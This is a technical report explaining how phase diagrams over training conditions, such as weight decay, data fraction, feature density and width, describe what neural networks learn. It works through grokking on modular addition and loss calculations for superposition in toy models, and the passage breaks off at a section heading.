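# Phase diagrams over training conditions as explanations of what neural networks learn

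## What a phase diagram of training shows

A phase diagram shows which state a system settles into under each combination of conditions. In the diagram for water, temperature runs along the horizontal axis and pressure along the vertical, and lines separate the regions for ice, liquid water and vapour. Each point represents one temperature and pressure, and the region it falls in gives the state. Heating the water at constant pressure moves the point sideways, and the ice melts or the liquid boils when the point crosses a line.

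Since 2022 researchers have drawn many charts of this kind for artificial neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples. Before training starts, the experimenter chooses how many examples to use, how large to make the network and several other things. Networks that differ only in these choices can end up handling the same task quite differently. A phase diagram of training maps which outcome training produces at each combination of such choices. How well the map explains what a network learned depends on how researchers made it and what they measured.

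### Control parameters, order parameters and boundaries

The control parameters of water are temperature and pressure, which the experimenter sets from outside. For a network, a control parameter is any condition the experimenter sets before training. A common one is weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, so that a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing errors.

An order parameter is a measured number that distinguishes one phase from another. For a magnet, it is the net magnetization, which is zero above a certain temperature and non-zero below it. For a neural network, it is a number measured after training, such as accuracy on examples the network has never seen, or the size of some group of weights. A phase diagram can show only the differences that its order parameter measures. If the order parameter is accuracy, the diagram puts two networks that reach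 the same answers through different internal computations in the same phase.

A phase boundary is the line where the outcome changes. In water, the two phases on either side of a boundary have equal free energy there. Free energy is the quantity that a system minimizes as it settles at a given temperature and pressure. In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda (2022) treat the lowest achievable loss as the counterpart of free energy. They write the loss as a prediction error plus a penalty a·R(w), where w is the weights, R(w) measures how large they are and a is the strength of the weight decay. L(a) is the lowest value of this sum for a given a. A phase transition of order n occurs at a value of a where the n-th derivative of L jumps and no lower derivative does.

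Suppose a network has only two possible solutions. In one, all weights are zero, which gives an error of 1 and no penalty, so the loss is 1 whatever a is. In the other, the network has learned something, with an error of 0.2 and an R of 2, so the loss is 0.2 + 2a. The learned solution has the lower loss below a = 0.4, and the all-zero solution has the lower loss above it. At a = 0.4 the best solution switches abruptly from one to the other, although neither solution itself changes. R falls from 2 to 0, and the slope of L falls with it. This is a first-order transition, the same type as melting. In a second-order transition, the weights of the best solution would shrink smoothly to zero as a rises, and only the rate of shrinking would change suddenly at the boundary.

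Ziyin and Ueda also define an order parameter more strictly than usual. It must be a single number, computed from the weights, such that minimizing a simplified loss over that number alone gives the correct L(a) for every a. Few order parameters in the experimental literature meet this standard. Most are convenient measurements that happen to differ between the phases.

The phase diagram of water shows equilibrium states, but very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point if nothing triggers the formation of ice. Training can similarly get stuck in a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. A map calculated from the lowest loss may therefore disagree with one measured by training networks, even if the calculation is correct about which solution is best.

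The other difficulty is that a change between phases may not be sharp. The line between liquid water and vapour ends at about 374 °C, and water can go from liquid to gas around that end without crossing a boundary. In strict usage, physicists also reserve "phase transition" for very large systems, because small ones usually change gradually. A map of training can easily hide a gradual change. If its maker colours every network above 90% accuracy blue and every other network red, the map will have a crisp line even where accuracy rises gently.

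### How one point on the map comes about

To make a map by experiment, a researcher picks a range of values for each of two control parameters, trains a network at every combination and measures the order parameter. Each grid point shows the result for one network or, more often, the average over several that differ only in their seed. The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, which include the initial weights and often the selection and order of the training examples. Near a boundary, two seeds may well give different outcomes.

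The number of networks trained at each point varies between studies. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained ten networks at each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, used three seeds for most settings and seven where they measured training time. Averaging reduces noise, but if half the runs at a point end in one phase and half in the other, the average lies in between, at a value that no single network has. Discarding the worst run shifts the map slightly from what training typically does towards what it does when it goes well.

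Even a 20-by-20 phase diagram with three seeds per point takes 1,200 training runs, which is the main reason the networks in this literature are so small. The standard network of Power and colleagues has two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting the table that turns symbols into numbers. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) reports that all its experiments ran within a few days on a workstation with two graphics processors.

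### The outcomes and the conditions

Some maps concern how a network stores information. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether an image patch contains a horizontal edge. A network may represent a feature as a direction in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A layer with two dimensions has room for two directions at right angles, so a third feature's direction has to overlap with at least one of them. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, which makes other features look slightly active when one feature is active. The harm from interference depends on how often features occur together, so the natural control parameter is feature density, the probability that a feature is active in an input. Papers often give the sparsity instead, which is one minus the density.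 Researchers also vary the network's width, the number of dimensions in a layer.

Other phase diagrams show whether a network has found a general rule. Memorization means fitting the training examples without generalizing to unseen ones. Grokking is generalization that arrives long after the network has fitted its training examples, so until then the network appears to have only memorized them. The main control parameters here are weight decay, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the training data fraction (the share of all possible examples used for training). The critical dataset size, a boundary along this last axis, is the amount of training data above which the generalizing solution is favoured over memorization.

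In-context learning is the ability to solve a new task from examples in the input, without any change to the weights. For example, the input might be several pairs of numbers that follow an unfamiliar rule, then a number whose partner the network has to supply. Researchers vary the task diversity K, which is the number of distinct tasks or items in the training data. If K is small, a network could do well in training by storing the K rules and recognizing which one applies, but it would then fail on a rule outside the set.

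### Modular addition

Most work on grokking uses one task, addition modulo a prime number. Power and colleagues used the prime 97, so the task is to add two numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. For example, 60 + 50 is 110, which leaves a remainder of 13.

There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 such sums, which fill a square table. The experimenter picks some of the cells at random as training data, say 30% or about 2,800, and leaves the rest blank. The network has to learn to fill in the blanks, a task Power and colleagues compare to solving a Sudoku. It receives numbers such as 60 and 50 as unrelated symbols and has to learn any order among them from the training sums. A network that had only memorized its 2,800 sums would answer all of them correctly, but on the remaining 6,600 it would do no better than guessing, which is right about once in 97 tries.

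The task is popular because the complete table is known, so a researcher can measure generalization exactly, and because the mathematics is well understood, which gives anyone who examines the trained network some idea of what to look for. However, a data fraction of 40% need not mean the same thing in two studies, because papers can count examples differently. In a simplified version of the task, Liu and colleagues count i + j and j + i as one example. Under that convention, a table for 97 numbers would hold only 4,753 entries.

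### Three questions that one map may seem to answer

A hypothetical phase diagram for modular addition has the fraction of the addition table used for training on one axis and weight decay on the other. At a certain weight decay in this diagram, networks trained on 40% of the table correctly predict the remaining entries, but networks trained on 20% do not.

A phase diagram shows the conditions under which an outcome occurs, at least within the range explored and with everything else held fixed. This is more informative than a correlation because the experimenter set the conditions. The data fraction, for example, is a cause in the modest sense that raising it from 20% to 40% changes the outcome.

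Explaining how the resulting network works means describing its mechanism, the internal parts of the trained network and the way they produce its behaviour. The description usually consists of circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out an identifiable computation. The imaginary map doesn't show the mechanism, because it records only how many blanks each network filled in correctly. There may be several ways to compute 60 + 50 modulo 97, and neighbouring networks in the same region might use different ones, so someone has to examine their internal parts to find out.

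A phase diagram of training doesn't by itself explain why training produced one network and not another. Water's phase diagram has the same limit. The line between ice and liquid water slopes the opposite way from that of most substances, because higher pressure lowers the melting point. The diagram shows this but doesn't explain it. Hydrogen bonds hold the molecules of ice in an open lattice, so ice takes up more room than liquid water, and pressure therefore favours the liquid. Given the change in volume and the heat needed for melting, thermodynamics predicts the slope of the line, and the diagram can then be used to test the theory.

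A phase diagram of training can help explain what a network learns if a theory predicts where the diagram's boundary should lie. Even a correct prediction leaves some doubt about the theory, because two theories with quite different accounts of the network's interior could predict the same boundary. How much such a prediction explains also depends on what counts as an explanation, which philosophers of science disagree about.

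### Maps with and without a time axis

Most phase diagrams of training, like that of water, have no time axis. Both axes are training conditions, and the colour shows the network's state at the end of training. Other diagrams put the number of training steps on one axis and follow a single network as it changes. Ziyin and Ueda plot both kinds for the same networks. One set of plots shows the loss and the order parameter at the end of training for many values of weight decay, and another shows them step by step.

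People use "phase transition" both for sudden changes during training and for boundaries between training conditions, so the two are easy to confuse. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, apply the term broadly to qualitative shifts over training time and over model size. They add that a network's behaviour and its internals need not change at the same moment, or equally abruptly. A sudden improvement at step 50,000 of a single run may reveal the order in which parts of the mechanism formed, but it is not a boundary in a phase diagram, because no training condition changed at that step.

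Grokking doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is defined partly by a delay, and a network's final accuracy does not indicate how long the network took to reach it. The labels on any phase diagram with a grokking region therefore depend on time, even if neither axis shows it. Liu and colleagues handle this by setting a limit on the number of steps and a threshold for the delay. Power and colleagues stopped most of their runs after 100,000 steps but let some continue for a million. A network that would generalize at step 200,000 counts as memorization under the shorter limit and grokking under the longer one.

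### Where the practice comes from

Physicists drew phase diagrams of learning long before deep networks became common. They used statistical mechanics, which derives the bulk behaviour of matter from that of its many particles and also applies to learning machines with many weights, if the machines are simple enough. The diagrams were calculated, often for infinitely large systems. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) proposed reviving this approach for deep networks. Its diagram has a load parameter on one axis, which falls when data are scarce or many labels are wrong, and a temperature-like parameter on the other. Above a critical value of the temperature-like parameter, the sharp change in generalization may disappear and leave a single phase, much as the line between liquid and vapour ends at a critical point.

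*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) still uses the older style in a diagram for Hopfield networks, simple models of memory that store patterns. One network, the teacher, generates noisy samples of a pattern, and another, the student, has to recover the pattern from them. The control parameters are temperature and the amount of data. The order parameter is the overlap between teacher and student, which is 1 when the student has recovered the pattern perfectly and 0 when it has learned nothing.

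In 2022 several groups applied the idea to trained networks within a few months of each other. In January Power and colleagues described grokking and plotted training time against data fraction. Liu and colleagues then mapped grokking over learning rate and weight decay, and described their work as a step towards a "statistical physics of deep learning". In September Elhage and colleagues used a phase diagram to find out when a network puts a feature into superposition. They began with a network that had two features and one dimension to hold them. It was small enough that they could write down the natural ways of storing the features, calculate the loss of each, and compare the calculated map with a measured one.

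## Superposition with two features and one dimension

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues copies its input to its output through a layer that is too narrow for it. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability 1 − p, where p is the feature density, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A table of weights W compresses the list into m hidden numbers, h = Wx. The same weights then expand the hidden numbers into n outputs:

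x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers as they are. The bias b is a list of n adjustable constants. Each feature has a column of W, which is the direction that represents it in the hidden layer. If the column is all zeros, the network does not represent the feature. The loss is the sum of the squared errors of the outputs, each multiplied by the importance of its feature. The experimenter sets the importances because some properties of an input matter more to a real task than others.

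With two features and one hidden dimension, W has two weights, w₁ and w₂. If they are 1 and −1, the features point in opposite directions and are called an antipodal pair. An input of (0.6, 0) gives a hidden number of 0.6, which expands to 0.6 and −0.6. ReLU turns the −0.6 into 0, so both outputs are correct. An input of (0.6, 0.5) gives a hidden number of 0.1 and outputs of 0.1 and 0, which are both wrong by 0.5. The pair fails only when both features are active. Without the ReLU, it would also fail on (0.6, 0), because the second output would be −0.6. A network without the ReLU never gains anything by storing more features than it has dimensions.

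Elhage and colleagues fixed the importance of the first feature at 1. They varied the importance r of the second, "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10, and the density of both features from 1 down to 0.01. The colour at each point, averaged over the best nine of ten networks, shows the size of w₂ and whether the extra feature shares its dimension with the first. Depending on r and the density, the network leaves out the extra feature, stores both features in superposition, or gives the extra feature the whole dimension and leaves out the first.

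### Where the loss curves cross

Each outcome corresponds to a simple choice of weights: (1, 0), (1, −1) or (0, 1). If the bias is zero, the expected loss of each takes only a few lines to work out.

The square of an active value averages 1/3. If w₂ is 0, the extra output is always 0, so its error equals the feature itself. The feature is active with probability p and its error is weighted by r, so leaving it out gives an average loss of rp/3. By the same reasoning, leaving out the first feature gives an average loss of p/3. The antipodal pair makes an error only when both features are active, which has probability p². Both outputs are then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6, so the pair's average loss is (1 + r)p²/6.

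Superposition has the lowest loss of the three when p is below 2·min(1, r)/(1 + r). This limit is 0.18 at r = 0.1 and 0.67 at r = 0.5. It reaches 1 when the features are equally important (r = 1) and falls back to 0.18 at r = 10, where the first feature is the one at risk of being dropped.

The formula also explains why the boundary lies where it does. Halving the density halves the loss from leaving a feature out but quarters the loss from interference, because interference requires both features to be active at once. Unequal importance works against superposition because the pair puts equal errors on both features, so the model represents the important feature less accurately in order to include one that may hardly matter.

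At r = 0.5, leaving out the extra feature gives a loss of p/6, and the antipodal pair gives a loss of p²/4. These losses are equal at p ≈ 0.67. As p increases past this point, the slope of the lowest achievable loss drops from 1/3 to 1/6 and the best value of w₂ jumps from −1 to 0, so the transition is first-order. Elhage and colleagues confirmed the jump in slope analytically for their own calculated diagram. They use "phase change" for any discontinuous change, whatever the size of the system. Here, the loss has a kink even with only two weights because the lowest achievable loss is the lower of two curves.

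### A solution missing from the list

The calculation compares three solutions chosen in advance. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the loss for all values of w₁ and w₂, again without a bias, and found a fourth solution. When features are dense and both are important, the best weights are roughly equal, at about 0.71 each. The network then outputs the average of the two features in place of each one. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime.

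In the conference slides *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, Gerraty (2023) located the boundary of this regime for equally important features. The antipodal pair is best only below a density of 0.58, whereas the three-solution formula puts the limit at 1. Other importances can be checked roughly by hand. The equal-weights solution has a loss of (1 + r)/2 times (p/3 − p²/4), which is lower than the antipodal pair's loss whenever p exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. For a network without a bias, the formula's limit is therefore too high at any r between 0.4 and 2.5, including the limit of 0.67 at r = 0.5. At r = 0.1, the equal-weights solution makes no difference.

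The networks used for the measured map do have a bias, which matters most where features are dense. A network with a bias can output the average value of a feature that it leaves out. If the feature is active in every input, the loss due to leaving it out falls from r/3 to r/12.

McGrath also found that between certain regions, the best weights change continuously from one configuration to another as the density changes. In McGrath's view, this explains a blurred patch on the measured map near the point where the three regions meet. Comparing a fixed list of candidates could not have shown this, because the list contains no intermediate configurations. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated the diagrams independently, found that they look quite different with activation functions other than ReLU. The boundary formula is therefore specific to ReLU, although the competition between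 leaving features out and letting them interfere is probably more general.

### Adding weight decay

None of the losses so far includes weight decay. The following calculation, which is this report's own, adds a penalty of λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss. For simplicity, it fixes the weight of every stored feature at magnitude 1. Storing nothing can now be the best option, because it avoids the penalty.

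| Solution | Weights | Expected error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing | 0, 0 | (1 + r)p/3 | 0 |
| Store only the first feature | 1, 0 | rp/3 | λ |
| Store only the extra feature | 0, 1 | p/3 | λ |
| Store both as an antipodal pair | 1, −1 | (1 + r)p²/6 | 2λ |

Superposition beats leaving out the extra feature when (1 + r)p²/6 + λ is less than rp/3. With r = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, this holds only for p between 0.067 and 0.6. Without a penalty, making features rarer always favours superposition, which wins at the same r for all p between 0 and 0.67. With a penalty, a very rare feature is not worth storing, because the benefit of storing it shrinks in proportion to p while the penalty stays the same.

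As density falls from 0.6 in this example, the best of the four solutions is the antipodal pair until p reaches 0.067, then the first feature alone, and below 0.03 neither feature. Stronger weight decay narrows the superposition region from both ends. For r up to 1, the region disappears when λ exceeds r²/(6(1 + r)), which is 0.028 at r = 0.5 but only 0.0015 at r = 0.1. A λ of 0.01 would therefore rule out superposition for an extra feature a tenth as important as the first. Including the equal-weights solution lowers the region's upper end in the example from 0.6 to about 0.53 and doesn't change the lower end.

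Fixing the lengths changes the type of transition as well as the density at which it occurs. A real network can shrink a weight without removing it entirely. If it stores one feature of importance 1 with weight w, the loss from that feature is p(1 − w²)²/3 + λw², which is lowest at w² = 1 − 3λ/(2p). The weight then shrinks smoothly to zero as p falls to 0.015, whereas in the table it drops abruptly to zero at 0.03. Ziyin and Ueda call this smooth change a second-order transition. The lower edge of the superposition region should likewise be at a lower density in trained networks than in the calculation. The prediction is reliable about the existence of a lower edge, but not its exact position.

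Bertolotti's blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* reports a sweep whose results have the shape that the calculation predicts. Bertolotti trained the two-feature network without a bias, varying λ from 0 to 0.1, the extra feature's importance from 0 to 5, and the sparsity from 0 to 1. Superposition appears in the middle of the resulting maps. The network stores nothing in a band along the very sparse edge, and this band grows with λ. Under strong weight decay, most networks store one feature or none.

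The agreement is only qualitative. Bertolotti's trained map is noisy, and Bertolotti acknowledges that it does not match the calculated one perfectly. The calculated map compares the same four solutions as the table, so only the trained networks provide independent evidence. The loss written in the post also halves the error term, while the code behind the calculated map does not, so a λ of 0.01 in the written loss is equivalent to 0.02 in the code. At r = 0.5, using 0.02 would narrow the range for superposition to between 0.16 and 0.51. Anyone comparing boundaries across the two maps would have to resolve this discrepancy first.

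Still, the hand derivation can be extended to include weight decay. It has separate terms for omission and interference, so we can add a third term and read off the new boundary. The original diagram has no weight decay axis, and its colours don't show what adding one would change. A later section considers whether being extendable in this way makes the derivation an explanation of the network's mechanism.

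### Triangles, pentagons and other arrangements

Elhage and colleagues repeated the exercise with three features in two dimensions. The network can now use superposition in two ways, by pairing the extra feature with one of the others or by pairing the two ordinary features and giving the extra one its own dimension. A pair adds a loss of p²/6 times the sum of its two importances, so the pair with the lowest loss always consists of the two least important features. If r is below 1, the extra feature is in the pair, and the limit on density is the same as before. If r is above 1, the two ordinary features share a dimension at every density below 1. The extra feature is then not in superposition, although the network as a whole is. The calculated map left out the possibility that all three features overlap with one another.

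With many more features, superposition turned out to be a family of arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions over a range of sparsities, and calculated for each feature what fraction of a dimension it had to itself. For feature i, with column Wᵢ, this dimensionality is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator adds up how far all features, including i itself, extend along its direction. A feature with a direction of its own scores 1. In an antipodal pair each feature scores 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2.

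The average number of dimensions per feature fell unevenly as sparsity increased. It stayed near 1 and near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity, where Elhage and colleagues described it as "sticky". The values for individual features also clustered at other fractions, each corresponding to a geometric figure with one feature at each corner. Four features in three dimensions form a tetrahedron, so each has 3/4 of a dimension. In two dimensions, three features form a triangle (2/3 each) and five form a pentagon (2/5 each). Eight features in three dimensions form a square antiprism (3/8 each), which is a cube with one face twisted.

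Larger arrangements often split into small figures at right angles to each other, so features in different figures do not interfere. With five features in three dimensions, three score 2/3 and two score 1/2, rather than all five scoring 3/5, because three form a triangle in one plane and the other two form an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. Elhage and colleagues compare this to ice, which is one phase on a simple diagram and several crystal structures on a detailed one. An order parameter that records only whether features overlap would put all these networks in the same region.

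*Spectral Superposition* (2026) derives much of this pattern from a single assumption, that the dimensionalities of all features add up to the number of hidden dimensions. The features must then fall into separate groups, each spread evenly over its own subspace, and a feature's dimensionality follows from the length of its column and a scale shared by its group. The assumption is based on the observation that trained networks come close to using their full capacity. The theorem restricts which arrangements are possible at full capacity, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that such geometric bounds do not predict which arrangement training produces. The arrangement also depends on the loss and the data. For instance, a quadratic model tends to form one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU model forms small figures, and correlated features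 can form clusters or cycles.

Elhage and colleagues studied how one arrangement changes into another by putting five equally important features into two dimensions, at a density of 0.05, and varying the density of one of them. When the densities are equal, the features form a regular pentagon. As one feature becomes rarer, the others move towards it and the pentagon deforms smoothly. When that feature is about 2.5 times as rare as the others, two antipodal pairs (digons) replace the pentagon, and the rare feature drops to zero. The loss curves of the pentagon and the digons cross at that point, so this is also a first-order transition, although gradual change precedes it.

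### The best solution and the one that training reaches

The pentagon experiment was hard to carry out because gradient descent, the standard training method, rarely got from one geometric arrangement to another. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained each network several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. The discarded runs were still useful because they traced each arrangement's loss curve past the crossing, where that arrangement was no longer the best. The clean boundary in the result shows where the best solution changes, but a single training run might end in either arrangement.

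The same problem exists even with two features. Gerraty showed that, for equal importance and no bias, both the antipodal pair and the equal-weights solution are local minima at every sparsity below 1, so any small change to the weights from either one raises the loss. A training run that starts with two positive weights can settle in the equal-weights solution even when features are very sparse and the antipodal pair is far better. McGrath noted that near a transition, fewer starting points may lead to the best solution than to its competitor.

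The clearest evidence on this gap comes from Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They studied six features in two dimensions, in the limit of extreme sparsity where exactly one feature is active at a time. In this limit they could write the loss as a formula and prove that regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. A hexagon, which stores all six features, has a loss of 0.048, compared with 0.069 for a pentagon, which leaves one out. An informal account of the same work, *growth and form in a toy model of superposition*, describes the hexagon as the global minimum.

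Chen and colleagues then compared two ways of learning from n training examples. Bayesian learning gives every setting of the weights a probability, called its posterior probability, which depends on how well the setting fits the examples and how plausible it was beforehand. The total probability of all networks close to a given polygon depends on a free energy, approximately

n × loss + complexity × log n + constant

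and the polygon with the lowest free energy dominates. Complexity here is a technical quantity, the local learning coefficient. For these two polygons it equals half the number of independent directions in which moving the weights raises the loss. It is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon. The difference of 1.5 arises because a pentagon leaves three numbers free to vary, the sixth feature's two weights and its bias, while a hexagon pins them down.

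With few examples the pentagon dominates, because many settings of the weights are nearly as good as the perfect pentagon. With more examples the hexagon's better fit outweighs this. The formula predicts a switch at n = 601. To check this, Chen and colleagues sampled weights according to their posterior probability, using ten datasets for each n, and counted the corners of the resulting polygons. The samples changed from mostly pentagons to mostly hexagons between 600 and 700 examples.

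Networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, did not make the same switch. Chen and colleagues trained them on 1,000 examples, well past the switch. They started 30 runs near a square arrangement and another 400 from posterior samples for n = 100. The loss kept settling on plateaus that matched known critical points, mostly variants of the square and the pentagon. Some runs dropped from a square to a pentagon, but the researchers observed none that went from a pentagon to a hexagon. They suggest that such a step may be possible but very unlikely, for example because a high barrier in the loss separates the two.

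Chen and colleagues chose the square starts to make runs pass through high-loss arrangements, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training from small random weights would find a hexagon. Elhage and colleagues, who trained from scratch at finite sparsity, remarked in passing that their models would not embed six independent features as a hexagon. That remark is consistent with the experiment, but it does not give a success rate either.

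Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link between the two kinds of learning. They conjecture that whenever training moves a network from one arrangement to another, Bayesian learning has a transition between the same two arrangements at some number of examples. Most of the moves they saw are consistent with this, but the analysis of two was inconclusive. The missing hexagons show that the converse is false. A phase diagram calculated from the posterior can therefore contain a boundary that networks trained by gradient descent do not cross.

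Training also stops at a discrete set of inferior solutions in other networks. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) examines related ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network. When the two networks have the same width, the final losses concentrate at a few separate levels, each belonging to a family of local minima. Making the learning network wider than its target destabilizes many of these minima, and training then gets stuck less often. The best solution is easier to calculate for a very small network, but training may be unusually unlikely to find it there. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) lists as an open problem whether gradient descent converges to such highly structured solutions in simple autoencoders, which, like the toy model, are trained to reproduce their inputs.

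A measured map can also be wrong because training ended too early. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a sweep that included networks with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions. Each feature could have had its own dimension, so none needed to overlap. Yet about 8% of the features counted as superposed at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82% did at 0.99. A rare feature appears in few training batches, so its weights receive few corrections, and a number of training steps that was enough for dense features was too small for sparse ones. The networks needed more steps and were not stuck in a local minimum. If the sweep had not included networks with as many dimensions as features, the effect of unfinished training would have been mistaken for superposition.

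## Superposition in larger toy models

For two features, it is possible to list the arrangements and calculate the loss of each, but this is infeasible for 10,000 features in several hundred dimensions. An approximate theory can instead treat the overlaps between features as random noise and estimate only the size of that noise, much as a physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The approximation might fail, so its predictions need checking against trained networks.

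### From partial to full representation

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses n features into m hidden numbers and then estimates the original features from those numbers. They used 10,000 features and many values of m. All features were equally important and had the same density, or probability of being active. This density is E/n, where E is the average number of features active in one input. In the main experiment E was 50, so the density was 0.005. Active features took random values between 0 and 2. The researchers used no weight decay and drew new inputs at every training step, so the networks had no fixed set of examples to memorize.

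The order parameter is based on the participation ratio

r = (Σᵢ sᵢ²)² / Σᵢ sᵢ⁴

where sᵢ is the length of the column of W that represents feature i. If k columns have the same length and the rest are zero, r equals k. Very short columns hardly count. Three columns of lengths 1, 1 and 0.1, for example, give an r of 2.02. The order parameter r/n is therefore roughly the fraction of features that the network represents.

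In narrow networks, some features had columns of substantial length and the rest had columns close to zero, even though all features were equally frequent and equally important. In wider networks, more features had columns of substantial length, and above a critical width m* all of them did. Guo and colleagues call these two phases partial and full representation. They classify the transition as continuous because the fraction r/n reaches 1 without a jump.

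Every run started with all columns at length 1, pointing in random directions. The narrow networks therefore began by representing every feature and dropped some during training, although no weight decay was pushing their columns towards zero.

The critical width separates networks that leave some features out from networks that leave none out, whereas the boundary in the smallest model separates networks with superposition from networks without it. In the larger models, r was larger than m at every width, so superposition exists on both sides of the critical width. At a density of 0.005, a network with one feature per dimension can always lower its loss by pairing one of those features with a left-out feature, for the same reason as in the smallest model.

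### Why a network drops a feature

Leaving a feature out causes an error equal to the feature's value whenever it is active. The square of an active value averages 4/3 in these experiments, so each omitted feature adds about (4/3)·(E/n) to the loss, regardless of width.

Storing the feature exposes it to crosstalk, the combined interference from the other active features. Each active feature adds to the stored feature's output its value multiplied by the overlap between the two features' columns. If n columns of length 1 are spread as evenly as possible in m dimensions, and n is much larger than m, their squared overlaps average about 1/m. With E features active, the crosstalk is then roughly random, with mean zero and variance (4/3)·(E/m). At E = 50 and m = 1,000, its standard deviation is about 0.26, compared with an average active value of 1.

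Crosstalk also reaches the inactive features, which outnumber the active ones by about 199 to 1. The network suppresses it with a negative bias, because ReLU turns any output below zero into zero. The bias has to exceed nearly all of the noise, or small leaks on 9,950 outputs will add up. Guo and colleagues calculate that in the limit of very sparse inputs the best bias is √(2 log(n/E)) standard deviations of the noise, where log is the natural logarithm. That comes to about 3.3 standard deviations here. Unfortunately, the bias also lowers the outputs of the active features. Longer columns can make up for this on average but not for every value at once, and the remaining error of each stored feature is about

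(2/3) · (E/n) · (E/m) · log(n/E)

Both losses contain the factor E/n, so their ratio depends only on how m compares with E·log(n/E). If m is much smaller, crosstalk costs more than omission and the network is better off dropping features. If m is much larger, it should store them all. The critical width is therefore

m* ~ E · log(n/E)

up to a constant factor. For E = 50 and n = 10,000 the expression equals 50 × 5.3, or about 265. With ten times as many features, but still 50 active at once, it rises only to 380. Doubling the number of active features to 100 raises it to 461. How many features compete for space at the same moment matters far more than how many exist.

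As the width shrinks, the network drops its features gradually rather than all together, because a dropped feature causes no crosstalk. If the network stores only a fraction f of the features, each stored feature has f times as much noise as it would if all were stored. The total loss from crosstalk therefore grows as f², while the omission loss that storage avoids grows as f. The best f rises steadily with the width and reaches 1 at the critical width m*, so the transition is continuous. By the same formula, storing every feature gives a lower loss than storing none once the width exceeds m*/2. Between m*/2 and m*, the network still leaves some features out, because each one it adds increases the noise on all the others.

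### How well the approximation fits

Guo and colleagues also evaluated their theory numerically, without assuming the limit used to derive the simple formula. The predicted number of stored features and the predicted loss agreed well with those measured in the trained networks. When they divided the critical widths for different values of E by E·log(n/E), the results coincided, as the formula implies.

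The constant is less certain. For the values used here, the limiting formula makes it 1, which would put the boundary at a width of 265, and at E = 50 the trained networks had reached the full phase by width 350. But the formula predicts that the critical width increases when active values vary more, whereas in the experiments it decreased, as the numerical version correctly predicts. The limiting formula also implies that the number of stored features per dimension stays constant up to the boundary, but in trained networks it peaked around the boundary. Guo and colleagues explain that the constant value would appear only if log(n/E) were very large, which no experiment can achieve.

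Well below the critical width, nearly all of the loss comes from omitted features, so it is proportional to E and hardly depends on the width m. Well above the critical width, in the full phase, the loss comes from crosstalk, grows roughly as E² and falls as 1/m.

In that phase the theory slightly overestimated the loss, and Guo and colleagues traced the error by measuring overlaps in a variant of the network whose columns all had the same length. The average squared overlap was as small as geometry allows, as the theory had assumed. But the noise was skewed, so large positive values, the only ones that get past the bias and ReLU, were rarer than in the bell curve the theory assumed. Training had therefore produced a better arrangement than random directions would. The theory predicts the boundary quite well without describing that arrangement, so we can't infer from a correct prediction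 of the boundary which features overlap with each other.

The sharpness of the boundary is also uncertain. A truly sharp boundary requires n, m and E to grow without limit. Physicists expect the order parameter to vary more between samples near a continuous transition. In repeated runs with ten seeds, however, the spread of r/n increased only mildly below the transition, and the spread of the loss had no peak near it. Guo and colleagues used a single seed for most settings and do not claim to have located the critical point precisely. Their evidence is stronger for how the boundary shifts with E than for its exact position.

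### The link to compressed sensing

The expression E·log(n/E) comes up in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing concerned with recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a small number of measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the whole list, like the hidden numbers of the toy model. If k of the n numbers are non-zero, on the order of k·log(n/k) measurements are enough, and a standard recovery method fails abruptly when there are too few.

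The compressed-sensing result concerns whether recovery is possible, while Guo and colleagues' result concerns whether storing every feature lowers the loss. Guo and colleagues find that both limits scale in the same way. They could have scaled differently, because a network might leave out features that a decoder could recover, or store features that it recovers badly.

In distillation, a small network, the student, learns to imitate a larger one. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), Sarkar and Deka start from compressed sensing and take the maximum number of features per dimension to be 1/(p·log(1/p)) for features of density p. Dividing n by this maximum gives E·log(n/E) again. According to Guo and colleagues, the loss of students distilled from a language model levelled off when their width was below this value, because they had discarded features. The result fits the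 toy model but doesn't test the comparison of costs, since Sarkar and Deka assume the capacity limit from the start.

### Features of unequal frequency

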